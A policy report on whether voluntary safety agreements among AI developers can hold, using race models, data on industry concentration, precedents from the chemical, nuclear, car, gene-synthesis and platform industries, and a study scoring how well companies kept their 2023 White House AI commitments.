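Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's system then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A further number, e, measures enmity. At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each chooses

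s = μ/(en)

or full safety if that comes to more than 1.

A team has more reason to cut safety when it has more rivals. A small cut improves its chance of winning by the same amount however many teams compete, but the added risk harms it only when it would have won anyway, which happens one time in n with n teams. With μ and e both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

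These percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. They show that the number of teams is only one of several influences on the risk. Halving the enmity reduces the chance of disaster from 80% to 60% with five teams, and from 50% to zero with two. Fewer teams are usually safer, but extra teams can reduce the risk if each team knows its own skill and skill counts for far more than cutting corners, because the winner is then more likely to be a very able team that has no need to take risks. With μ at 10 and e at 1, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

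One result is that teams that know each other's skill take more risks than teams that know nothing, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. But monitoring an agreement requires information about whether rivals kept their promises, not how capable they are. An auditor could in principle confirm that a company ran its tests without telling competitors how good its model is.

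More recently, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the number of firms with a different model, in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts it towards speed and makes a catastrophe more likely. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though each expects a net loss. Dziuda told UChicago News, in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. A firm that can convincingly commit to moving slowly should also induce its rivals to slow down, which is the most direct support in this literature for voluntary commitments. But such a commitment is hard to make convincing because developers can easily revise their own policies.

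#### Why two firms may be too many

A large enough prize can break an agreement between just two firms. Suppose each firm earns $10 billion a year under the agreement and has a discount factor of 0.9, so that keeping to it is worth $100 billion. If one firm secretly skipped safety work, it would gain a 20% chance of a decisive lead worth $1 trillion, for an expected value of $200 billion. The firm would cheat even if failure left it with nothing, and the agreement would collapse even though the discount factor is well above the 0.5 that two firms need to sustain price-fixing. If the lead were worth $300 billion, the gamble would be worth $60 billion and the agreement would hold. Retaliation also stops being a deterrent, because the loser of a winner-take-all race cannot punish the winner.

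*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that fear of a catastrophe does not restrain either firm from racing if the catastrophe would harm every competitor equally, whoever caused it. The risk then appears on both sides of each firm's calculation and cancels out, so its size has no effect on the decision to race.

That assumes a firm's restraint does nothing to reduce the danger. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume instead that the danger comes from pushing the most advanced technology further, so it stops growing if both firms stop. Each firm continues whatever the other does when the risk is low compared with the profits, but when the risk is high, each prefers to stop if the other does too. The chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have described roughly this latter position. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought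 he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei agreed, but said that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

Whether the two firms stop depends on what they can see and what they believe about each other. If each sees at once when its rival stops, and each knows its rival is rational, neither will go beyond a certain limit. Both may continue until disaster strikes if they learn slowly enough that the other has stopped, or if each thinks it likely enough that its rival is the type that never stops. Faster detection can do harm for a while, because it tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

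Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument for the limit extends to more than two firms, as long as every firm can observe all the others. This suggests that having few firms helps mainly by making it easier for them to observe and trust each other, and that two secretive rivals could do worse than ten transparent ones. Companies in a small group can also be unequal. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a study with human participants, found that being behind causes unsafe choices, so the company that is behind may be the most likely to break an agreement.

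How much of this applies to AI depends on how much a firm would gain by getting ahead, which nobody knows. Writers in Lawfare argue that no firm can gain a decisive lead, because the competition has no end point, rivals quickly copy what the leader has learned, and AI products have few of the network effects that keep customers with the first successful firm. If they are right, the gain from cheating is smaller and agreements are easier to sustain. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) argues that a firm may also prefer to be second. Hasty deployment can bring the rewards of being first, but a firm that waits can learn from its rivals' experiments at no cost.

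### How concentrated is AI?

The AI industry has several layers, and the number of firms that matter varies by layer. The table shows the position CNAS described in May 2026, using figures from late 2025 and early 2026.

| Layer | Leading firms | Share or position |
|---|---|---|
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia | About two-thirds of the market at the end of 2025 |
| Manufacture of advanced chips | TSMC | Most production, concentrated in Taiwan |
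| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | About two-thirds of the world market between them |
| Frontier models | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Leaders in capability, with Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek also in contention |
| All general-purpose models | Many developers | Models that anyone can download hold about 30% |
| Applications | Many firms | Still changing, with no clear leaders |

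An agreement covering two-thirds of the market would need one company to sign in chip design and three in cloud computing. The cloud figure is for all cloud services. It may overstate the three companies' share of the computing power that AI developers use, because other companies have been building data centres specifically for AI.

Counting the leading developers of frontier models is a matter of judgement, because there is no comparable measure of market share. With three developers, the price-fixing formula requires a discount factor of 0.67. Including the four challengers raises this to 0.86 and means that any agreement has to cover companies in both the United States and China. Entry is expensive, which should help an existing group to hold together. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the cost of developing a leading model at up to hundreds of millions of dollars and described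 the market as highly concentrated. But DeepSeek and other fast followers have come close to the leaders for much less money, and an agreement among the leaders does not restrain them.

There may be fewer independent decision-makers than companies. Google designs chips, runs data centres and trains frontier models, so its signature could cover three layers of the industry. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral, and it tied its investments in OpenAI to commitments to buy Nvidia chips.

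Which layer to count depends on what the agreement is meant to achieve. If the aim is to keep dangerous customers away from large amounts of computing power, a government needs the cloud companies, and signatures from three of them would achieve much of that. To limit where advanced chips go, it would start with Nvidia, although CNAS expects a single giant to be harder to bargain with than a small group. If it wants developers to test their models before release, concentration among chip and cloud companies does little to help directly, because the developers have to run the tests.

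## What have voluntary agreements achieved in other industries?

Voluntary schemes in older industries have mostly produced small improvements, and researchers often disagree about whether the schemes caused them. In *Reality Check* (2007), the economists Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer collected evaluations of programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan. The effects were typically modest, often around 5% beyond what firms would probably have done anyway, and none was dramatic.

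The difficult part of judging a voluntary programme is estimating what firms would have done without it. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency launched the 33/50 programme, which asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. The agency measured the cuts from 1988, three years before the programme began, so a company whose releases were already falling by 10% a year would have met both targets by continuing at that rate. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) recount in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* that even studies comparing participants with other firms have reached different conclusions about whether the programme worked.

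The five schemes below differ in how many firms took part, who monitored the firms and what happened to those that did not meet their commitments.

### Chemicals: Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The main US trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with Responsible Care, six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The association required all its members, which produced most of the industry's output by volume, to adopt it.

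The codes specified what a firm should set up but not what results it had to achieve. A company had to reduce its waste but could choose its own target, so it could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress. The association could expel persistent offenders but had never done so by 2000, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another.

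King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cut their emissions faster than other chemical firms. They used the emissions reports that American plants must file with the government, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. Then they compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

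Large firms, firms with well-known names and firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Attracting dirtier firms is not a failure in itself, since they have the most to fix, but members then improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own earlier record. That test is weak because it relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox found no sign in either test that membership sped up improvement.

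The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the same decade, so members' figures alone could have made Responsible Care look very successful. King and Lenox also found that non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, and suggested that the programme may have turned outside attention towards them. If so, Responsible Care did some good by prompting improvement at firms that had not joined.

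Later estimates that account for which firms chose to join show worse results for pollution and better results for safety than earlier ones did. From 1988 to 2001, toxicity-weighted pollution was about 16% higher at members' plants than at comparable plants, but membership was associated with between 0.7 and 3 fewer accidents a year for every 100 plants. One plausible reason is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. The safety benefit may not have lasted, as Li and colleagues found no such benefit for 1995 to 2010.

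Members also gained in another way. Before the programme, an accident at one chemical company lowered the share prices of others in related businesses. This happened much less afterwards, according to Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, which describes research by King. The programme apparently reassured investors even though it had not made its members cleaner.

#### Outside certification

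The association first tried peer review, in 1996. Two years later a campaign group phoned companies' facilities and asked for information that the programme required them to share, and only 25% were willing and able to provide it. From 2005 the association required companies to be certified by an outside auditor and to renew the certification every three years.

This is probably the closest precedent for the US accord's reliance on auditors, and the results are discouraging. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change and found no discernible average effect on emissions across 821 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants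 and found no significant effect on accidents either. There may still be an effect too small for the data to detect.

The auditors certified management systems. A company can pass such an audit with a well-documented system for setting and reviewing its goals, even if the goals are unambitious. An AI auditor who confirms only that a developer's controls exist would similarly fail to check whether they are adequate.

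The trade body, now called the American Chemistry Council, still publishes its members' progress. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that auditors visit nearly 1,200 facilities and that members' hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6% since 2017. These figures alone cannot show whether the programme caused the fall, because non-members' emissions may have fallen too, as they had in King and Lenox's data 25 years earlier.

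### Nuclear power: the operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December the American nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that inspects its own members. Rees judged it a surprising success in *Hostages of Each Other*, the standard account of the institute. The title refers to how an accident at the worst-run plant could ruin all the utilities.

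The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry and described its methods in 2011. At that time 26 utilities ran all 104 American power reactors, at 66 sites, and INPO inspected every site every two years. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks at each plant. Roughly a third were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from the industry, including experts from rival plants who came for that one inspection.

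INPO then graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5 but never made the grades public. Once a year, its president gathered the 26 chief executives privately and revealed every grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, and INPO had not given that grade since the late 1980s.

Besides avoiding embarrassment, utilities had a financial reason to seek top grades, because their mutual insurer charged lower premiums to sites that earned them. The oil spill commission also expected the insurer to quickly consider cancelling the cover of any utility that left INPO, though none had left. In 2011 the insurer could look at the ratings in INPO's offices but not take copies, but the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) states that the insurer now receives INPO's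 evaluation reports. If INPO learns that a utility has broken federal rules and not reported it, INPO must make sure that the regulator finds out. INPO can also take a complaint to a utility's board and, as a last resort, suspend the utility's membership.

From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including workers asleep on the job. INPO sent letters, held meetings and scheduled more inspections, but the owner's response did not satisfy it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants, then ordered a shutdown. When the owner proposed a plan for restarting, INPO criticized the plan so severely that several top executives lost their jobs. INPO was well informed, but its peer pressure had not been enough until the regulator, which Rees called a "gorilla in the closet", closed the plant.

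World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* (2010) reports results that INPO's chief executive gave the oil spill commission. A typical reactor produced about 63% of its maximum output in the 1980s and 91% by 2010. The average reactor went from about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year to none, and workers' routine radiation exposure fell by a factor of six.

INPO can't take all the credit for these large improvements. Federal regulation also changed after the accident, and the operators gained decades of experience. Because every utility joined, there were no American non-members to compare them with. An AI agreement that every frontier developer signed would also lack a comparison group. The oil spill commission concluded only that INPO "does appear to have helped". The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has at times criticized INPO's inspections as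 not rigorous enough and questioned whether a body paid by the industry can be impartial.

The rise in output also suggests why the utilities cooperated. Many of INPO's recommendations would have been worth following for the profit alone, since going from 63% to 91% means 44% more electricity from the same reactor, and a plant with few emergency shutdowns is both safer and more profitable.

### Cars: the 140-gram pledge

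In 1998 the European car makers' association, ACEA, promised that its members' new cars would emit an average of no more than 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. That was about 25% below the 1995 average of 186 grams. The Japanese and Korean associations made the same promise for 2009. Members of the three associations sold about 90% of the cars bought in the European Union, according to DieselNet's *EU: Cars*.

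ACEA's voluntary agreement was unusually well specified. It set a numerical target for 2008, covered nearly the whole market, and came with an official system for monitoring emissions from new cars. But Zemo Partnership's *European regulations for new car CO2 emissions enter into force* reports that average emissions had fallen only to 158 grams by 2007. With one year left, the industry had delivered 28 of the promised 46 grams. ACEA missed the target by 10 grams or more.

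The pledge bound each association as a group, and no company had its own target. A manufacturer that sold heavy cars with high fuel consumption could hope that others would bring the average down. Progress was uneven. In 2008 BMW cut its average emissions by 10% and Mazda by 8.2%, while nine of the 14 largest manufacturers managed 4% or less, according to Zemo Partnership's *European new car CO2 emissions fell 3.3% in 2008*. Good monitoring let everyone see that the industry was falling behind its target, but nobody could fine the companies responsible.

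The pledge does not account for all of the reduction that did occur. Transport & Environment's *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) attributes the fuel-saving models that appeared in 2008 to record oil prices, new car taxes based on emissions, and an approaching binding law. Transport & Environment is a campaign group that wanted such a law, but the first two causes are hard to dispute.

The law, passed in 2009, set each manufacturer a limit of 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre, which applied to 65% of its new cars in 2012 and all of them in 2015, according to the International Energy Agency's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009 on emission performance standards for new passenger cars*. By 2015 the official average had fallen to about 120 grams, but part of that fall appeared only in laboratory tests, because the gap between test results and emissions on the road had widened.

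Any judgment of the pledge depends on what would have happened in 1998 without it. If the European Union was ready to legislate then, the industry gained more than ten years without a binding limit. If it was not, the pledge produced some early reduction and a public record of failure that made the law easier to pass. Transport & Environment believes that recognition of this failure led to the binding targets. That fits the theory that firms comply when the threat of legislation is credible, although here the threat became credible too late for the industry to meet its target.

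### DNA synthesis: screening orders

Some companies make DNA to order from genetic sequences that customers send them, so someone could try to buy the pieces of a dangerous virus. In 2009 five of these companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members agree to compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and to check who the customer is. The consortium later grew to several dozen members, and it has long estimated that they have about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity.

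That share is much less reassuring here than it would be for cars. If the companies that sell 80% of cars reduce their cars' emissions, they achieve most of the possible benefit. But someone who wants to build a virus needs to find only one supplier that does not screen orders. Screening also costs money and delays orders, so a company outside the consortium can undercut its members, and legitimate customers have little reason to pay extra. AI safety testing resembles DNA screening in this respect more than it resembles car emissions, at least for risks that a single careless developer could cause.

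Members do their own screening, and the main penalty available to the consortium is expulsion. Nobody can count the attacks that screening has prevented, so the best evidence comes from trying to defeat it. In 2023 Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, using simple tricks to disguise them. Thirty-six shipped the fragments, including members of the consortium, so recruiting every remaining company would have solved only part of the problem.

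The United States tried to influence the non-members through their customers. A federal framework published in 2024 told government-funded laboratories to buy only from suppliers that screen, so suppliers that refused would have lost those sales. In May 2025 an executive order ordered a revision of the framework.

### Online platforms: the disinformation code

The European Union's Code of Practice on Disinformation began in 2018 as pure self-regulation. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla were the first technology companies to sign, followed by Microsoft and TikTok. They promised, among other things, to remove fake accounts, label political advertising and give researchers access to data, and they reported on their own compliance. When the European Commission reviewed the code in 2020, it complained of inconsistent application, missing definitions and a lack of indicators for measuring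 progress.

A stronger version of the code in 2022 had 34 signatories, 44 commitments and 128 more specific measures. Signatories could still choose which commitments to accept. The largest platforms had to report every six months in a common format, but the code itself contained no fines. Twitter, one of the handful of platforms that mattered most, left in May 2023 under its new owner, Elon Musk, and the code gave the other signatories no way to stop it.

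By then the European Union had passed the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In February 2025 the Commission recognised the code as a formal code of conduct under the act, effective from July. Complying with the code became one way for a platform to show that it was managing those risks, and platforms' annual audits began to cover their commitments under it.

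The code became more enforceable, but it also became less demanding because several companies cut their commitments before the change took effect. Google, for example, told the Commission that it would not build fact-checking into its search results or YouTube's rankings. Companies had given up little by making promises that nobody could enforce, but now an auditor was going to check whether they kept them.

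Twitter, now called X, was still bound by the Digital Services Act after it left the EU's voluntary code of practice on disinformation. In December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million under the act for its misleading blue check marks, its poor advertising archive and its obstruction of researchers. Researchers have not established whether the code reduced the amount of disinformation that Europeans see, because nobody agreed on a baseline in 2018 and the platforms control most of the data.

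### Did the concentrated industries do better?

The disinformation code was easy to agree because a few companies ran most of the services that Europeans used. But having few firms was not enough to make it the most successful agreement. One company left the code, and others cut back their commitments as enforcement approached.

Nuclear power has the best record, and its 26 utilities were a larger group than people making the group-size argument usually have in mind. There were more than 20 car makers, covering 90% of their market, and anyone could follow their progress towards the target in official data, whereas INPO kept its grades confidential. They still missed the target by a wide margin. Individual car makers faced no consequences for this, whereas a badly run nuclear plant faced higher premiums and a regulator that could close it.

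The nuclear utilities also had less reason to cheat. King and Lenox point out that government regulation limited economic competition among them, so a utility that spent more on safety did not lose customers to a cheaper rival. Frontier AI developers compete hard and have no such protection. The utilities had not always cooperated, either. Rees's interviewees said that before the Three Mile Island accident, each utility was an "island unto itself". The accident and the threat it created changed their behaviour, even though the number of utilities had hardly changed.

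Concentration probably helped INPO to operate. The oil spill commission expected a similar body to be harder to create in the oil industry, which is more fragmented and has many more sites to inspect. Its other reasons were that oil companies use varied and fast-changing technology, guard their designs from one another and worry that joint safety work will lead to antitrust claims. AI has few leading developers, as nuclear power did, but in these other respects it looks more like oil.

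The commission also described a voluntary programme that failed among a small group of very large firms. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began letting global investment banks assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly underestimated how much a fall in house prices would hurt them.

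The chemical industry is a clearer example of how concentration can help recruitment. In 1990 only 130 of about 1,500 firms belonged to Responsible Care, but they owned roughly a third of the plants. The biggest and best-known companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation, so they joined without much persuasion. Members' pollution record afterwards was no better than non-members', although they probably had fewer accidents in the early years.

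King similarly argues in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes have an outside threat that disciplines members and an impartial check on compliance. INPO had the threat, and its checks were expert, if not clearly impartial. The car pledge had good checks but no timely threat. Responsible Care added auditors in 2005 but still had few ways to punish poor performers.

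These five cases cannot isolate the effect of concentration because they differ in many other ways that could explain the results, including the strength of the law behind them, the ease of measuring harm and how far safety paid for itself. They are also famous, so they may not be typical. A proper test would compare schemes with the same rules and penalties in industries with different numbers of firms. The five cases do rule out the simplest version of the argument, that firms will keep an agreement just because a few of them cover most of the market.

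| Scheme | Firms and coverage | Monitoring | Sanction | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care (US chemicals) | 130 firms in 1990, 160 in 1996; most of the industry's output | Self-assessment; outside certification from 2005 | Expulsion, unused by 2000 | Emissions fell no faster than at non-members; fewer accidents in the early years; no detectable effect from certification |
| INPO (US nuclear power) | 26 utilities in 2011; every power reactor | Inspection of each site every two years by staff and peers | Grades shown to other chief executives, higher premiums, referral to a regulator that can close plants | Shutdowns and radiation exposure fell sharply, with no comparison group |
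| 140-gram pledge (cars in the EU) | More than 20 companies in three associations; about 90% of sales | Official emissions data | None for individual firms; the prospect of a law | 158 g in 2007; ACEA missed its 2008 target by at least 10 g; binding limit followed |
| Gene Synthesis Consortium | 5 firms in 2009, later several dozen; about 80% of capacity by its own estimate | Members screen their own orders | Expulsion | No measure of harm prevented; 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments in a 2023 test |
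| Disinformation code (EU) | A few large platforms among 34 signatories in 2022; most major services until Twitter left | Companies' own reports; audits from 2025 | None at first; fines under the Digital Services Act for breaking the act itself | No reliable estimate; one major departure and reduced commitments |

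## Did companies keep the promises they made to the White House in 2023?

Companies kept some of these promises, kept others only in a weak form, and published too little for outsiders to judge the rest. The commitments had no equivalent of INPO's inspectors or the official emissions data on cars, so researchers and journalists had to rely mostly on what the companies chose to disclose.

Seven companies made the commitments on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

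### The eight commitments

The text was three pages long. Wang and colleagues did the most thorough study of compliance, and the last column of the table shows the average score they gave the 16 signatories.

| Commitment | What it asked for | Could an outsider check it? | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts attack the model to find flaws, covering a list of risks from bioweapons to self-replication | Partly; the list is specific, but the amount of testing is not | 35% |
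| Information sharing | "Work toward" sharing safety information with companies and governments, and join a forum for it | Only the forum membership | 53% |
| Model weight security | Restrict access to weights, store them securely and detect insider threats | Hardly; the promise is specific, but the evidence is internal | 17% or 23% |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who report flaws | Yes | 34% |
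| Content provenance | Mark AI-generated audio and images, and offer a tool to detect them | Yes | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish capabilities, limitations, suitable uses and test results | Yes | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | "Commit generally" to safety research, privacy and protecting children | Hardly; the wording is too vague | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and AI education | Hardly; almost any project counts | 35% |

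Wang and colleagues had to make some odd decisions because the wording was vague. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although they note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The text also had a narrow scope. The July version applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model then released. Read literally, it let a company behind the leaders keep releasing models without being bound by any of the promises that used this definition. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best, which closed most of that gap but still left out the company's smaller and cheaper models.

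Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, noticed other omissions soon after the announcement. The provenance promise did not cover AI-generated text, and the commitments did not explain how red-teaming results should affect the decision to release a model. A company could find a serious flaw, publish its findings and release the model anyway without breaking its promise.

### How the study scored companies

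Wang and colleagues used the wording of the eight commitments to divide them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, then scored 16 companies on each. They counted only what companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. After collecting each company's main documents, they used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to look for more and reviewed the pages it found. A company got one point if its documents showed that it had met the indicator, and zero if the evidence fell short or the search found nothing.

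Two of the four researchers independently scored all 480 items and agreed on 363 of them, or 76%. Two people scoring at random would agree about half the time, so this is less impressive than it sounds. All four discussed the remaining 117 items and settled on a score for each.

For example, the White House's July text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), calls for "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". To meet the study's criterion for this indicator, a company had to show that it restricted access to the weights themselves, not just to data or code.

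OpenAI passed because it had described an internal service that controls access to sensitive resources, including weights. Inflection failed because it had mentioned restrictions only on data and code. Anthropic also failed because it had discussed tools for managing access in its policy without saying that they restricted access to weights. Cohere failed because it had said that only employees who need it can reach its cloud infrastructure, which the researchers didn't count as restricting access to weights. But Google passed because only staff with a business need have access, and Wang and colleagues' explanation of that score doesn't mention weights either. It is hard to see why Google's statement passed and Cohere's didn't. Palantir passed automatically because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models.

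### What the scores were

The average company scored about half (52% in the paper's published abstract, 53.3% in its results section). OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Every company published its models' capabilities. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market incentives, since a list of capabilities is also an advertisement. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every risk on the White House's list, and only they had a standing arrangement to share non-public safety information with the government. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI.

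Model weight security had the lowest average score, at 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which has full marks in the higher figure and zero in the lower one.

The zeros for Meta, IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI are less concerning than those for Apple and Inflection. The first four were scored on models whose weights anyone can download. The commitment covers only proprietary and unreleased weights, so it applied to these models only until they were released. Apple and Inflection kept their main models' weights private, so the commitment still applied to them.

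The high average for content provenance is also misleading. Eight companies got full marks because their main models did not produce audio or images. The other eight still averaged about 84%, the best result for any commitment. Most of them were already working on a shared industry standard for labelling content, which probably made this promise easier to keep.

The study scored third-party reporting more strictly than the promise required. Companies had agreed either to set up a bounty for reporting flaws in their AI systems or to add those systems to an existing bounty programme. The study counted these as two indicators, so a company that kept the promise by doing only one scored 50%. If either is enough, all seven of the first signatories and Adobe kept this promise, but the other eight companies did not.

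### Why did the first signatories score higher?

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69.0% on average, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed in September. Automatic points on the four provenance indicators make the gap look smaller. Without those indicators, the averages would be about 64% and 36%.

This appears to support the argument that concentration helps. Tim Fist, then a fellow at CNAS, commented that the first seven companies included most of those able to build frontier systems (CNAS, 2023). The government had therefore reached most of the relevant industry by negotiating with seven companies, and those companies later did better than the rest.

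All the signatories belonged to the same industry and faced the same lack of monitoring. Comparing them can therefore show which kinds of company did more, but not whether they would have done less in an industry with 50 frontier developers.

Size and age do not explain the gap well. Apple and Nvidia were among the largest companies in the world and scored 13% and 50%, while Anthropic, which was far smaller, scored 80%. IBM is more than a century old and did better than most of the later signatories. Anthropic and Inflection were both founded in the early 2020s, but their scores were 43 points apart. The first group also did not have much more time, with about 17 months before the cut-off compared with nearly 16 for the second.

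A company's line of business fits the results better. The White House wrote the commitments for developers of frontier models, then asked companies such as Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, to sign nearly the same text. Palantir earned 14 points, seven of them automatically, for promises that did not apply to it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments matched the first signers' existing business practices more closely than the later signers'. If so, the gap mostly reflects which companies the government approached first. Those were the frontier developers, which had the most reason to test their models and publish the results whether or not they signed.

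Another possible explanation is cooperation within a small group. Five days after the July announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six companies had the six highest scores, averaging 74.4%, while the other ten signatories averaged 40.7%. The forum has published technical reports partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments, so it may have raised its members' scores. Membership itself was worth two points out of 30, which accounts for at most seven of the 34 percentage points between the groups. The rest could be due to the forum's influence or to its members being the leading developers.

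Inflection was the only first-round signatory outside the forum, and it scored 37%, the same as Adobe and Stability AI. When it signed, its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, called the promise to have outsiders attack its models "a pretty significant commitment" (Carrier Management, 2023). Inflection later said it had an internal safety team and commissioned outside experts to do this, but it gave so little detail that it scored zero on all three red-teaming indicators. Its promise may have lost much of its value in March 2024, when Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff.

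### What a company publishes and what it does

A low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Salesforce said it had carried out 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones, yet scored zero for red-teaming because it had not described them in enough detail. It may well have done more testing than some of the companies that got the point for external red-teaming. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI each got that point by taking part in a single public challenge in August 2023, a month before they signed.

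Companies also have a good reason to keep some security measures secret, since a detailed account of how they protect their model weights could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that at least one company had disclosed something for each of the three indicators. A company can say that it has a programme for detecting insider threats without explaining how the programme works, but only Anthropic said it had one. Alternatively, a company could let an auditor examine the details in private, but the 2023 commitments did not provide for this.

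High scores need the same caution. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, based on its published report on its o1 model. But an employee quoted in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* said that, earlier in 2024, the company had arranged a party for the release of GPT-4o before it knew whether the model was safe. The study's rules excluded such evidence, which made the scoring more consistent but meant that a company's score depended on what it said about itself.

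The scores also don't measure the commitments' effect, because the study gave companies credit for work they had done before they signed. Salesforce's point for protecting children rests on a source from 2019. Meta earned two points for a climate partnership and a free course in deep learning that it had described in 2022. The researchers' search covered everything since the start of 2023, more than six months before the first companies signed. Without scores from before July 2023, or from similar companies that never signed, nobody can tell how much of the 52% is new.

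### The companies' accounts and the first anniversary

Eight of the signatories, including Salesforce and six of the first seven companies to sign, published some account of how they were meeting the commitments. Wang and colleagues praised Anthropic for a page that matches each of its promises to specific actions, but disagreed with some of the other accounts. Meta said it had met the promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the commitment was to share information with companies and governments, and the researchers gave credit only for information that was not already public. Salesforce cited a bounty programme without saying whether it covered the company's own AI systems.

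The companies had not promised to report on their progress after six months, so outsiders who wanted more information had to ask for it. MIT Technology Review contacted the first seven companies for the anniversary in July 2024, and all but Inflection replied. It found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less evidence of information sharing, public reporting and rewards for outsiders who find flaws. Correspondence released by the Brennan Center for Justice (2025), a policy institute at New York University, shows that it was still asking Amazon by email for a statement on the company's progress in December 2024.

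Transformer's anniversary article was more critical. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked AI companies' safety practices, told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. For example, the bounty programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the White House text specifically mentions this. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous cyber abilities, which could be considered a precursor to self-copying.

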